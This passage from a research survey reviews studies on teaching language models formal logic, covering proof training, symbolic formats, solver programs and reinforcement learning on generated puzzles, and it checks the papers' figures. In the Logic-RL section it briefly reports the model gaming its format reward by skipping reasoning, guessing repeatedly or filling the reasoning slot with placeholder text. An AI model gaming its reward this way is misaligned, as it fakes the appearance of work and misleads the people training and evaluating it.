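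Xia and colleagues proposed four tests of whether a model reasons, none of which require examining its internals. The model should still succeed when formulas replace the variables, when proofs are deeper than in training, and when the formulas are more complex. It should also be able to find several valid proofs of the same statement. They published results for depth and complexity, but none for the variety of proofs. Template Transformation helped more with complex formulas than with deep proofs, as one would expect, since it makes formulas more complex without adding proof steps.

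The researchers argue that falling accuracy does not mean the models cannot reason, because Boolean problems can be very hard for any method. That is true of large problems, but their printed examples have only two or three assumptions, which fit together in an obvious order. The conference version of *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* describes the decline as sharp and calls for "fresh approaches". All the test problems use the same notation as the training data, so the results do not measure reasoning in English.

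### Proofs compared with labels

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) tested whether training on proofs works better than training on labels. Their dataset, PITA, has more than 23 million propositional statements written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They trained some models to output only whether a statement is always true, and others to write a proof first. The proofs include dead ends, so a model can show that a statement is false by running out of things to try.

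The models were trained on the shorter half of the proofs and then tested on statements that needed longer ones. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for Qwen2.5-Coder, using the 7-billion-parameter model for the pigeonhole problems and the 32-billion-parameter model for the rest.

| Type of statement | Labels only | Proof, then label |
|---|---|---|
| Any mixture of "and", "or" and "if" | 78.6 | 88.3 |
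| "If" only | 34.8 | 76.4 |
| Is p in a list joined by "or"? | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Pigeonhole problems | 83.4 | 36.6 |

The pigeonhole problems are about whether two pigeons must share a hole, and their proofs can be extremely long. The proof-writing model gave no answer in 49.4 per cent of these tests. Tong and colleagues conclude that written proofs help most when the statements are varied and the proofs fairly short, and can hurt when the statements are similar and the proofs long.

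Both tests that the label-only models won used data that made it easier to answer without a proof. One involves finding p in a list, which hardly requires one. In the other, all the pigeonhole statements come from just 36 conditions with their brackets in different places, so a model could learn to recognise a condition without solving it.

The largest advantage of training on proofs over training on labels is partly due to the mix of labels in the data. In the training set, 99.0 per cent of the "if" statements were true, compared with only 14.3 per cent in the test set, so training on labels rewarded answering "true". Giving true and false statements equal weight reduces the advantage from about 42 points to between 7 and 11. Training on proofs therefore seems to protect a model from a misleading mix of labels, as well as teaching it something about longer problems. But Tong and colleagues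 found that the proof-writing models sometimes gave the right label after an invalid proof.

### English or symbols?

The FineLogic study, *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, compared ways of writing the same proof. Its researchers wrote out the solutions to their 12,700 training problems from FLD and ProntoQA in four styles:

- **English:** every step is a sentence, such as "Let's assume that this wormhole is catadromous."
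- **Structured symbols:** the solution defines its symbols, translates the facts and then reasons in symbols. The same assumption becomes B(a).
- **Filtered symbols:** the same, but with only the facts that the proof needs.
- **Direct symbols:** the facts appear in symbols without any definitions.

The researchers applied three tests to each step of a model's solution. A step is valid if it follows from its premises, relevant if a later step uses its conclusion, and atomic if it applies only one inference rule. A solution passes a test only if all its steps do.

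GPT-4.1-mini judged validity and atomicity, and was right about more than 98 per cent of 200 steps that people had checked. With an error rate of 2 per cent, it would misjudge at least one step in about 18 per cent of ten-step proofs, so the totals are approximate. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent. The untrained model had worked examples in its prompt.

| Training | FLD, all | FLD, 16 to 19 steps | Multi-LogiEval | All steps valid | All relevant | All atomic |
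|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 32.0 | 59.4 | 4.5 | 17.4 | 1.6 |
| English | 67.5 | 46.0 | 71.3 | 40.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Structured symbols | 63.2 | 58.5 | 59.7 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Filtered symbols | 66.7 | 62.5 | 50.8 | 21.8 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| Direct symbols | 52.8 | 27.5 | 53.9 | 33.7 | 10.2 | 25.1 |

Training on English proofs generalised better to other problems. English was the only style that clearly improved Llama's score on Multi-LogiEval, which was not part of the training data, and it also gave the other model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, its best score on that test. The researchers suggest that English works better because pretraining data contains far more of it. This is consistent with the results of Hua and colleagues, whose models did poorly on English problems after training on bare symbols.

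Training in structured symbols produced more atomic proofs than training in English in both models, but the results for validity were mixed. Llama wrote entirely valid proofs more often after training in English (40.9 against 35.0 per cent), and Qwen more often after training in structured symbols (35.3 against 27.6 per cent). Most of the training also made irrelevant steps more common.

On the longest problems, which were deeper than any in training, Llama did best when trained on filtered symbols. Qwen did best when trained on English, so the advantage of filtered symbols may not hold across models. Half of these problems are provable and none has the answer "unknown", so always answering "proved" would score 50 per cent. The English-trained Llama scored below that, at 46.0 per cent, despite its strong overall score.

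The filtered style also shows why checking the steps matters. Its answer accuracy on FLD came within a point of the English style's, but its proofs were entirely valid only about half as often. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 got 77.3 per cent of its FLD answers right, but only 13.1 per cent of its solutions were valid throughout. Some of these models must be reaching correct answers through faulty steps, unless the judge often misread solutions in an unfamiliar format.

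The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. After the models were trained in English, the classifiers were better at identifying which steps could come next from Llama's activations, but hardly improved with Qwen's. They could not identify the final answer much earlier in the proof for either model. The training therefore seems to have improved how the models work through a proof more than their ability to predict its result.

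### An invented language

In *Rosetta-PL*, Baek, Esua-Mensah and colleagues (2025) tried to separate logic from familiar language. They translated 25,214 mathematical statements from Lean into an invented language, then fine-tuned GPT-4o to label each one true or false, without having to write proofs. The dataset's name refers to propositional logic, but the example they print is an algebraic equation.

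They used two translation schemes, Key 1 and Key 2. Key 1 replaces related symbols with symbols that are also related to each other, so that ">" and "<" become "»" and "«", and adds a reversed copy of the statement. Key 2 replaces each character with the one ten places later in the computer's character code, and swaps the two sides of comparisons and implications. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

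| Test problems | Key 1, before | Key 1, after | Key 2, before | Key 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the training data, translated | 23.3 | 96.4 | 26.7 | 94.2 |
| New, translated | 4.0 | 97.7 | 4.2 | 89.0 |
| From the training data, in Lean | 73.5 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| New, in Lean | 91.8 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 64.2 |

Baek and colleagues conclude that models learn better when a translation preserves logical relationships. In their text they give the Key 2 score on new translated problems as 64.1 per cent, but in their detailed results 64.1 is the score on new problems in Lean and 89.0 is the score on new translated problems. The keys therefore differ by about 9 points on new translated problems, not 33.

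Even that difference may have little to do with logic. The new problems come from MiniF2F, a collection of competition problems for computers to prove, so nearly all of its statements are presumably true. If about three quarters of the training statements are true, a model that answered "true" to every statement in Lean would score about 75 per cent on those and nearly 100 per cent on the new ones. The Key 1 model scored 76.7 and 100. An untrained model that answered "false" to most of the unreadable translations would score about 25 per cent and close to zero, which is roughly what the untrained model scored.

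The fine-tuned models did better than this on translated problems from the training data, but they could have memorised those. Baek and colleagues do not report how many of the statements are true. A test with equal numbers of true and false statements would show whether the models learned more than a preference for answering "true".

### Programs that do the reasoning

A model can also use a formal language to hand the deduction to another program. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, tested this on 66 reasoning tasks. The models either answered in ordinary text or wrote a program in Python, Z3 (a solver that finds values satisfying logical conditions) or CSP (a list of variables, their possible values and the constraints on them). Most models did best in ordinary text. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 66.7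 per cent in text and 53.0 per cent in CSP.

The researchers used rejection-sampled fine-tuning to improve a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o attempted each training question several times, and they kept only the attempts whose program ran and gave the correct answer. They added these solutions to general training data. The method relies on the assumption that correct solutions are better training data than incorrect ones, which other researchers have tested directly. The table compares the fine-tuned Qwen model's results, in per cent, with those of a model trained on the general data alone.

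| Format | Accuracy, general data | Accuracy, with formal data | Programs that ran, general data | Programs that ran, with formal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.7 | 52.7 | n/a | n/a |
| Python | 40.0 | 44.0 | 75.4 | 83.5 |
| Z3 | 27.1 | 34.8 | 68.2 | 76.5 |
| CSP | 20.0 | 37.0 | 52.2 | 68.1 |
| Average | 34.0 | 42.0 | 65.3 | 76.0 |

Jiang and colleagues write in their introduction that accuracy rose by more than 10 per cent. The average gain in accuracy was 8.0 percentage points, while the share of programs that ran rose by 10.7 points.

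The improvement in Python came entirely from more programs running. Among Python programs that ran, about 53 per cent gave the right answer both before and after the added training. For CSP, that share rose from about 38 to 54 per cent, so the model also became better at describing the problem correctly. The solver or the Python interpreter carries out the steps, so these gains do not show that the model became better at deduction. The 3-point gain in ordinary text comes closer to showing that, though the added data included text solutions to questions from the same kinds of tasks.

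Training on one format did not always help with others. In separate experiments, training on Python improved results in all the formats, while training on CSP raised CSP accuracy by 28.1 points but lowered accuracy in Python by 15.8 points and in Z3 by 8.9. A model that had learned the logic behind the problems should not have become so much less accurate in other notations. It may have kept writing CSP-style programs when the task called for another format.

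### Proofs by contradiction and general reasoning

The most direct test of transfer to general reasoning in this group had a negative result. Marchiafava, Sen and Moua (2025), in *Synthetically generated proofs in Propositional Logic and Language Model reasoning performance*, generated pairs of propositional statements from four letters and their negations. They gave each pair to E, an automatic theorem prover, which tried to derive one statement from the other by assuming the conclusion was false and finding a contradiction. They collected 10,000 successful proofs, used a program to translate them into English, and fine-tuned two Qwen2 models on them with LoRA.

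They tested the models on school arithmetic (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux), predicting what short programs do (CRUXEval), and puzzles about who lives in which house (ZebraLogic). These are the percentages correct:

| Test | Questions | 7B, before | 7B, after | 1.5B, before | 1.5B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 80.06 | 78.09 | 43.29 | 22.37 |
| MMLU-Redux | 2,778 | 67.53 | 66.99 | 41.11 | 38.52 |
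| CRUXEval | 800 | 37.88 | 36.88 | 9.88 | 11.25 |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on every test, but each fall is less than 1.5 standard errors if the scores before and after training are independent. The smaller model's arithmetic score fell by 20.92 points, about 12 standard errors, so the training clearly did some harm. Its MMLU-Redux score fell because it left more questions unanswered, 13.32 per cent compared with 7.74 per cent before training. It was right on about 44.5 per cent of the questions it answered, both before and after training.

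Marchiafava and colleagues suggest that the training failed to help because many of the tests need first-order logic, which is richer than propositional logic. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models also did not improve on ZebraLogic puzzles. Those puzzles have a limited number of houses and owners, so they can be written entirely in propositional logic.

The narrowness of the proofs is a more likely cause. They all use the same method and the same four letters, and they all succeed, so the models were not trained to recognise when a conclusion does not follow. Some are also trivial. In the example the researchers give, the premises include b, and the conclusion, "(not a, or b) and (b or c)", follows immediately from b. FLD×2, which produced much wider gains, includes problems with no answer, as well as the distractors and varied rules that seemed to matter in Morishita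 and colleagues' experiments.

Model size alone cannot explain the result, because FLD×2 improved an 8-billion-parameter model. The amount of data may matter more, since Morishita and colleagues used ten times as many problems. But FineLogic used only slightly more than Marchiafava and colleagues and still improved its models on logic tests. Those tests were much closer to the training data than school arithmetic is, so a smaller dataset may be enough to improve performance on similar logic problems but not on arithmetic.

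The training method, LoRA, could also have cancelled out a benefit, because it has no penalty against forgetting. When Morishita and colleagues trained without their penalty, their smaller model lost much more in mathematics than in general knowledge, as the smaller Qwen2 model did here.

Marchiafava and colleagues conclude that getting better at propositional proofs does not improve general reasoning, but they report no proof-writing scores before or after training, so it is also unclear whether the models learned to write the proofs at all. If they did not, there was little to transfer. Training the same models in the same way on 10,000 FLD×2 problems, and scoring their proofs as well as the four general tests, would show how much of the failure was due to the data.

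## Reinforcement learning on logic problems with checkable answers (2025 to 2026)

Marchiafava and colleagues trained their models only on complete, successful proofs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model instead learns from its own attempts, including failed ones. Interest in the method grew after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that had learned to reason at length this way. DeepSeek published the model's weights but not its training code or data, so other groups tried to reproduce the result on a smaller scale, several of them using logic problems.

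Logic problems suit reinforcement learning because a program can generate as many as needed and adjust their difficulty, for example by adding characters to a Knights and Knaves puzzle. A program can also check the answers exactly, if the checking code is correct.

That last condition sometimes fails. *Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 36 puzzle tasks for reinforcement learning, each with its own generator and checking program. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) trained on a corrected version because the original had several faults. For two of the puzzles, the original checking program accepted only one stored solution although others were valid, so training would have discouraged some correct answers. Language models helped write the checking programs for *AutoLogi* (2025), another puzzle collection, and about 3 per cent of the checks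 contained errors.

### How a model learns from a group of attempts

Most of the studies in this section use a form of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the checking program gives solution i a reward Rᵢ, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The group-relative advantage of that solution is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

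Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and solutions with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose a model attempts a puzzle eight times and solves it twice. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If the model later solves the puzzle six times out of eight, the advantages become 0.58 and −1.73. A success or failure therefore has a stronger effect when it is rare.

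If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This is why adjustable difficulty matters so much. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, skips such groups. It also limits how far one update can go. With the usual settings, training gives no further benefit for making a word in a solution more than 28 per cent more probable than before, or more than 20 per cent less.

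Every word in a solution gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a valid step, a mistake or a lucky guess. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) discourages guessing on yes-or-no problems by letting the model answer that it doesn't know, for a reward of 0, while a wrong answer gets slightly less than −1. A random guess then averages slightly less than 0, so answering "I don't know" has a higher expected reward. Without this third option, changing the rewards for right and wrong answers from 1 and 0 to 1 and −1 would leave the advantages the same, because the formula subtracts the mean reward and divides by the spread.

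### Logic-RL: training on one kind of puzzle

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles. They used REINFORCE++, an algorithm related to GRPO that did better in their tests. A fully correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1.5 and a missing or unreadable one lost 2. The model gained another point if it put its reasoning and its answer in the right places, and lost a point if it didn't.

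They had to tighten the format rules several times because earlier versions let the model skip the reasoning, guess repeatedly, or fill the space for reasoning with phrases such as "thinking process here".

The training puzzles had three to seven characters. The table shows the percentage of puzzles the model solved at each size.

| Characters | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
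| Before training | 49 | 40 | 25 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| After training | 99 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 91 | 80 | 67 |

The score on eight-character puzzles shows that the training transferred to larger puzzles than the model had practised on. Xie, Gao and colleagues also report that accuracy rose by 125 per cent on AIME and 38 per cent on AMC, another American mathematics competition, although the training included no mathematics. These are relative gains. A closely related model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 6.3 per cent on AIME 2024 in another study, and a 125 per cent rise from there would be about 8 percentage points.

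The study doesn't show what caused the gain in mathematics. During training, the average response grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model may have benefited from working at greater length. But length alone is not enough. In one comparison, one model's responses became slightly shorter while its accuracy rose, and another model's responses grew without any improvement, though the two runs also differed in settings and puzzle difficulty.

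Xie, Gao and colleagues then compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using the memorisation score from the earlier Knights and Knaves study. They fine-tuned on the shortest correct solutions produced by the original model. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on new puzzles only slightly, while the memorisation score rose quickly. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy much more, with little or no rise in memorisation.

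They conclude that models memorise with supervised fine-tuning and generalise with reinforcement learning, but the comparison favoured reinforcement learning. The original model solved only 2 per cent of seven-character puzzles, so it could supply few solutions to the hardest ones for supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new solutions, which get better as it trains. In the earlier study, supervised fine-tuning had also helped models solve new puzzles.

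### SynLogic: training on 35 tasks

*SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) widened the training to 35 tasks, including Sudoku, ciphers, Minesweeper and puzzles about liars. It set the difficulty range for each task by testing other models. The upper limit was the hardest setting at which DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini could solve a problem at least once in ten attempts. The lower limit was the easiest setting at which ordinary chat models failed at least half the time.

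The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 33,000 problems and a 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 easier ones. They removed eight tasks from the smaller model's training because it never solved any of their problems, even in easier versions, and so could not learn from them. Both models started from base versions of Qwen2.5, which have had pretraining but no training to follow instructions. The table shows scores in per cent for the trained models, the base versions and Qwen's own instruction-trained versions. KOR-Bench tests unfamiliar rules that require little outside knowledge, and BBEH is a harder successor to BBH.

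| Model | KOR-Bench | BBEH | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 11.6 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 64.6 |
| 7B, instruction-trained | 38.6 | 12.4 | 6.3 | 76.4 |
| 7B, SynLogic | 48.1 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 71.8 |
| 32B, base | 10.9 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 68.6 |
| 32B, instruction-trained | 54.7 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 82.2 |
| 32B, SynLogic | 62.2 | 25.5 | 19.6 | 82.0 |

The gains over the base models are very large, but they exaggerate how much reasoning improved. The 32B base model scored slightly lower than the 7B one on both logic tests, so the base models were probably failing to give usable answers. The instruction-trained models are a better comparison. On BBEH, the 32B SynLogic model scored 8.0 points higher than its instruction-trained counterpart, while the 7B one scored 4.4 points lower.

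The logic tests also share some tasks with the training. Liu, Fan and colleagues took many of their training tasks from KOR-Bench, BBH and BBEH, and wrote new generators for them. They checked that no test problem appeared in the training data, but a model that had, for example, practised sorting words by unusual rules would have an advantage on a test that includes that task.

Next they mixed the logic problems with mathematics. A 7B model trained on equal amounts of both did about as well in mathematics as one trained for the same number of steps on mathematics alone, and scored almost 10 points higher on KOR-Bench. The model trained on both had seen only half as many mathematics problems, so logic problems seem to be a reasonable substitute for some of them. Mixing logic with code gave similar results.

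Liu, Fan and colleagues also trained two 32B models for the same number of steps, one on mathematics and code and the other with SynLogic added:

| Training data | BBEH | KOR-Bench | LiveCodeBench (coding) | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 18.5 | 58.6 | 39.5 | 34.5 | 55.2 |
| Mathematics, code and SynLogic | 28.6 | 65.0 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 57.5 |

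The researchers conclude that SynLogic brings significant generalisation benefits. The model clearly improved on the logic tests, but those tests share tasks with the training data. The gain of 1.3 points on AIME 2024 amounts to less than half of one of its 30 problems. The gain of 2.3 points on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, is smaller than the standard error of either score, about 3.5 points. The safest conclusion is that adding logic problems to the training did not harm the model's mathematics, coding or science.

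### Does more variety help?

Chen and colleagues report that adding Enigmata's puzzles to the training of Seed1.5-Thinking, a large reasoning model, improved its results on AIME and GPQA Diamond. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* tested the effect of new kinds of task more directly. It started with 400 task families written by people, then used AI agents to write new families with different rules, each with a generator and a checking program, for a total of 953.

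Before a new family was accepted, independently written solvers had to agree on the answers, and other agents then had to reach the same answers from the text alone by writing their own code. In one sample, 55 of 100 attempts passed. Each accepted family cost an average of $1.18, and 88 per cent of the budget went on checking.

After 240 training steps, a model trained on the new problem families scored 75.5 per cent on BBH, compared with 72.1 per cent for one trained on the original families. On AIME 2025, the scores were 14.0 and 11.0 per cent. But the new set also contained more problems. When each set had 236 problems, training on the new families led to scores that were on average 0.3 points higher in logic and 1.0 point higher in mathematics after 240 steps.

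A larger test matched for size used Enigmata. The agents created new versions of 30 of its puzzle types, and the researchers trained one model on the original puzzles and another on the new ones. The two sets had 8,776 and 8,758 problems. These are the percentages correct after 240 steps:

| Test | Original puzzles | New puzzles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 61.8 | 67.3 | +5.5 |
| SynLogic | 22.3 | 24.3 | +2.0 |
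| BBEH | 16.3 | 17.2 | +0.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.5 | 16.4 | +4.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.3 | 23.4 | +2.1 |
| MATH-500 | 83.6 | 82.7 | −0.9 |

The number of training problems cannot explain these gains. The 4.9 points gained on AIME 2025 amount to only about one and a half of its 30 problems. Besides adding variety, the new families in the main experiment had programs with more complicated branches and loops than the original ones, and models trained on them wrote longer solutions. When the researchers compared models that had generated the same number of tokens, about half of the advantage remained.

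The benefit also depended on the type of question. On KOR-Bench, the model trained on the new families outscored the one trained on the original 400 by 13.2 points on logic questions and 9.6 points on questions about invented operations, but by only 1.2 points on spatial puzzles.

Combining logic with mathematics did not help on every test either. Adding the new families to a set of AIME problems from past years raised the average over five mathematics tests by 5.4 points after 240 steps, but lowered the score on ARC-AGI's pattern puzzles from 3.8 to 1.9 per cent. Adding ARC-AGI puzzles to that mixture raised the ARC-AGI score to 11.2 per cent but lowered the mathematics scores. The researchers suggest that models do better on ARC-AGI when they recognise a pattern without deriving the answer in writing. Responses were indeed shorter after training on the mixture with ARC-AGI puzzles.

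Most of these experiments used Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not yet learned to reason at length. When the researchers started from a version that already could, training on the new families left its BBH score at 89.3 per cent and raised its BBEH score from 30.0 to 31.1 per cent. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 71.7 to 74.1 per cent, a gain of less than one problem.

### How ScaleLogic builds its problems

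It is hard to tell why one problem in a puzzle collection is harder than another, because a larger Sudoku and a longer cipher differ in many ways. ScaleLogic, the problem generator from *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, controls proof depth and the range of logical words separately.

Each problem asks which of four statements follows from a list of facts and rules. Working backwards, the generator might develop a proof of depth two like this:

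1. Choose a conclusion: "Alice is norvu."
2. Add a rule that leads to it: "If Alice is tebly and Alice is quond, then Alice is norvu."
3. Support each condition with another rule: "If Alice is fimra, then Alice is tebly" and "If Alice is drosk, then Alice is quond."
4. At the chosen depth, stop and state the remaining conditions as facts: "Alice is fimra" and "Alice is drosk."

The generator builds a proof like this for each of the four statements, then corrupts one axiom (a fact or rule stated in the problem) in three of the proofs. It either deletes the axiom or, if the problem uses "not", reverses part of it. For example, it might change the first rule in step 3 to "If Alice is fimra, then Alice is not tebly." Each new condition uses a new word, so each statement has only one derivation, and corrupting one axiom in it makes the statement unprovable.

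The model can't tell in advance where a proof is broken, so it usually has to follow all four proofs. But if the generator deletes the last rule of a proof, the word in that conclusion may appear nowhere else, and the model can dismiss the option immediately. A simple chain of depth 16 has 17 axioms, so this would happen only about once in 17 deletions. The researchers also checked 1,000 problems from each configuration with the Z3 solver, and every answer was correct.

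The problems come in five levels of expressiveness, each of which keeps the features of the previous ones:

- **Implication only:** every rule has one condition and one conclusion, so a proof is a simple chain.
- **Conjunction:** a rule can have two conditions, and the model has to establish both.
- **Negation:** conditions and conclusions can contain "not".
- **Disjunction:** a rule can conclude "A or B". To make use of A, the model has to rule out B or show that B leads to the same result.
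- **Quantification:** a rule can apply to anyone, and the model may have to use it for more than one person.

Disjunction therefore adds reasoning by cases, which Richardson and Sabharwal had found missing from earlier training data. None of the levels includes proof by contradiction.

### The cost of deeper proofs

The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for each level and maximum depth. For a maximum depth D, the training problems had depths spread evenly from 1 to D. At each training step the model learned from 256 problems, with eight attempts at each. The researchers counted the number of steps, T, that it took to reach 90 per cent accuracy on new problems of the same kind. They found that

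T = a × D^γ,

where a and γ are constants for each level. Doubling the depth multiplies the number of steps by

a(2D)^γ / aD^γ = 2^γ.

| Level | γ | Cost of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Implication only | 1.05 | 2.1 times the steps |
| Conjunction | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| Negation | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| Disjunction | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| Quantification | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

The measured step counts fit the formula well. With implication only, depth 24 took 20 steps and depth 48 took 40. With quantification, depth 8 took 98 steps and depth 14 took 414. That is 4.2 times as many, close to the formula's 1.75^2.60 ≈ 4.3. If the pattern continued, depth 28 would take about 2,500 steps. But the researchers warn that they fitted each curve to a limited range of depths, mostly with one training run per depth, so the pattern may not hold far beyond that range.

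Richer logic also makes the problems longer and adds more kinds of words, but neither explains the difference between levels. Problems that use only implication have about 3,000 tokens at depth 96, and the model learned to solve them in 80 steps. Problems with quantification have about 744 tokens at depth 8 but took 98 steps. Adding meaningless phrases such as "and True" and "or False" to the simplest rules left γ almost unchanged, at 0.98 compared with 1.06 for the plain rules at the same depths.

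The formula is compatible with Morishita and colleagues' explanation for FLD, in which the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with depth, because a ScaleLogic statement has only one derivation. A solver working backwards therefore has only one rule to use at each step, and an ideal program could solve the problems in time proportional to proof length. The modest growth in the amount of training needed may not extend to problems where the model has to choose between many plausible routes.

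The order of training problems mattered too. At the conjunction level, γ was 1.33 when the maximum depth increased gradually during training, 1.70 when all depths appeared from the start, and 2.36 when the model trained only on the deepest problems. This is probably because the model starts by guessing on deep problems. A quarter of its guesses are right, and training then reinforces reasoning that didn't lead to the correct answer. On shallow problems, a correct answer is better evidence of correct reasoning. Xie, Gao and colleagues had found only a slight benefit from gradually increasing difficulty with Knights and Knaves, where lucky guesses are much rarer.

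### Transfer to mathematics and science

The ScaleLogic researchers tested their models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two mainly in science. Training with quantification at depths up to 14 raised Qwen3-4B's average from 49.39 to 60.05 per cent, a gain of 10.66 points. The best averages for the two simplest levels were only about 52 per cent. The longer training runs at the richer levels don't account for the difference, because after about 100 steps at each level, the gain was 2.32 points with implication only and 6.33 points with quantification.

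The model's score rose by 22.1 points on AIME 2024 and 11.3 points on AIME 2025. These two benchmarks have just 30 problems each but account for almost two fifths of the total gain across the eight benchmarks. Scores on the other six rose by 8.7 points on average. The model also improved on MMLU-Pro's science and technology questions, from 68.45 to 77.00 per cent. When the researchers repeated the deepest quantification training with Qwen3-8B, its average score rose by 9.60 points.

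Several control experiments tested what caused the transfer, all using quantification problems with depths up to 8 and about the same number of training solutions. One used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce correct proofs. Two others used reinforcement learning, but one rewarded answers only for their format and the other gave rewards at random. The table gives the percentage of problems solved correctly, including those in ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about houses and their owners.

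| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Average of eight benchmarks | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.35 | 49.39 | 64.70 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.30 | 24.08 | 4.12 |
| Reward for format only | 37.43 | 49.36 | 62.48 |
| Random reward | 32.17 | 48.06 | 61.52 |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.30 | 55.72 | 75.10 |

The runs with format-only and random rewards show that the gains did not come from practising the answer format or from reinforcement learning on the same text without a useful reward. Earlier studies such as Logic-RL and FLD×2 had no such controls.

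The result for supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret. The model did best on new ScaleLogic problems but lost half of its average score elsewhere. Its ZebraLogic score of 4.12 per cent is extremely low for multiple-choice questions, so it had probably stopped answering other kinds of question properly. It was trained on short proofs with no exploration, at ten times the learning rate used for reinforcement learning, and without a penalty for forgetting like the one Morishita and colleagues used. A better comparison would fine-tune the model on the long, correct solutions that the reinforcement-trained model writes. These controls therefore show that this form of fine-tuning caused severe forgetting, but not that every form would.

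The researchers also trained the same model on random satisfiability problems made with SATURN's generator, and the average rose to 54.15 per cent. This increase was about three quarters of the gain from ScaleLogic at depth 8, so much of the benefit was available from another kind of logic problem. Larger satisfiability problems eventually stopped improving the average, while deeper ScaleLogic problems continued to improve it.

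### Whether the written steps were valid

The reward in ScaleLogic depends only on the final answer, so the researchers checked the reasoning separately. They used a theorem prover to check the statements in 1,768 correct solutions from the model trained at depths up to 8. The solutions averaged about 50 statements each, and 94.6 per cent of all statements followed from the problem. In 89.4 per cent of the solutions, the final answer followed from earlier statements. The researchers consider this a low estimate because their method doesn't recognise some valid arguments, such as eliminating the other options.

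This is a better record than many of the models in the FineLogic study had, although the two studies measured validity differently. Rewarding correct answers can therefore produce mostly valid reasoning when guessing is less reliable than working through the proof. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), whose training tasks come from the Reasoning Gym puzzle collection, argues that this is not guaranteed. A valid step may also have no influence on the answer. To test for that, researchers would have to change a step and see whether the model's answer changed.

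### What a limit on depth says about learning a rule

The quantification models also solved problems deeper than any they had trained on. But for the models trained at depths up to 12 and 14, accuracy approached 25 per cent, the score for guessing, at about three times the training depth.

A program that applies modus ponens correctly will solve a problem of depth 42 as reliably as one of depth 14, given enough time, because the rule can be applied any number of times. The trained models had evidently not learned such a procedure, though they may have learned the individual rules and made occasional mistakes that added up over a long proof.

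A rough calculation suggests that occasional mistakes cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose a model gets through each level of depth with the same probability r, and guesses among the four options whenever it fails. Its accuracy at depth d is then

r^d + (1 − r^d) / 4.

To average 90 per cent over depths 1 to 14, the model needs a per-step reliability, r, of about 0.981. If r stayed the same on longer problems, the model should score about 69 per cent at depth 28 and 59 per cent at depth 42. The trained model scored 40 per cent at depth 28 and would be close to guessing by depth 42, so each step must become less reliable as the problem gets longer.

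One possible cause is the length of the solutions. The model could write at most 8,192 tokens during training. The researchers raised the limit to 32,768 for the deeper tests, which gave the model room to finish, but it had no practice at keeping track of so much text. In that case, the difficulty would be organising a long search rather than applying a rule. Giving the model an unfinished proof of depth 42 and asking only for the next step would help to distinguish these two difficulties. ProofWriter's iterative version worked similarly, and its accuracy hardly fell on proofs deeper than those in its training data.

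Models trained on deeper problems also solved deeper test problems, and the depth they could handle grew roughly in proportion to the training depth. This is evidence against a fixed depth limit in this kind of network, at least at these depths. But if the proportion holds, doubling the depth a model can handle requires doubling its training depth, which takes about six times as many steps when the problems include quantification.

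Much larger models that had not been trained on ScaleLogic also did worse as depth increased. On tests of 30 problems at each depth, GPT-4o was close to guessing by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20, while Qwen3.5-397B was still above chance at depth 32. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3.5-397B matched the trained 4-billion-parameter model at depth 28, and it has about a hundred times as many parameters.

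## New skill or better use of an old one: what logic training changes in a model (2025 to 2026)

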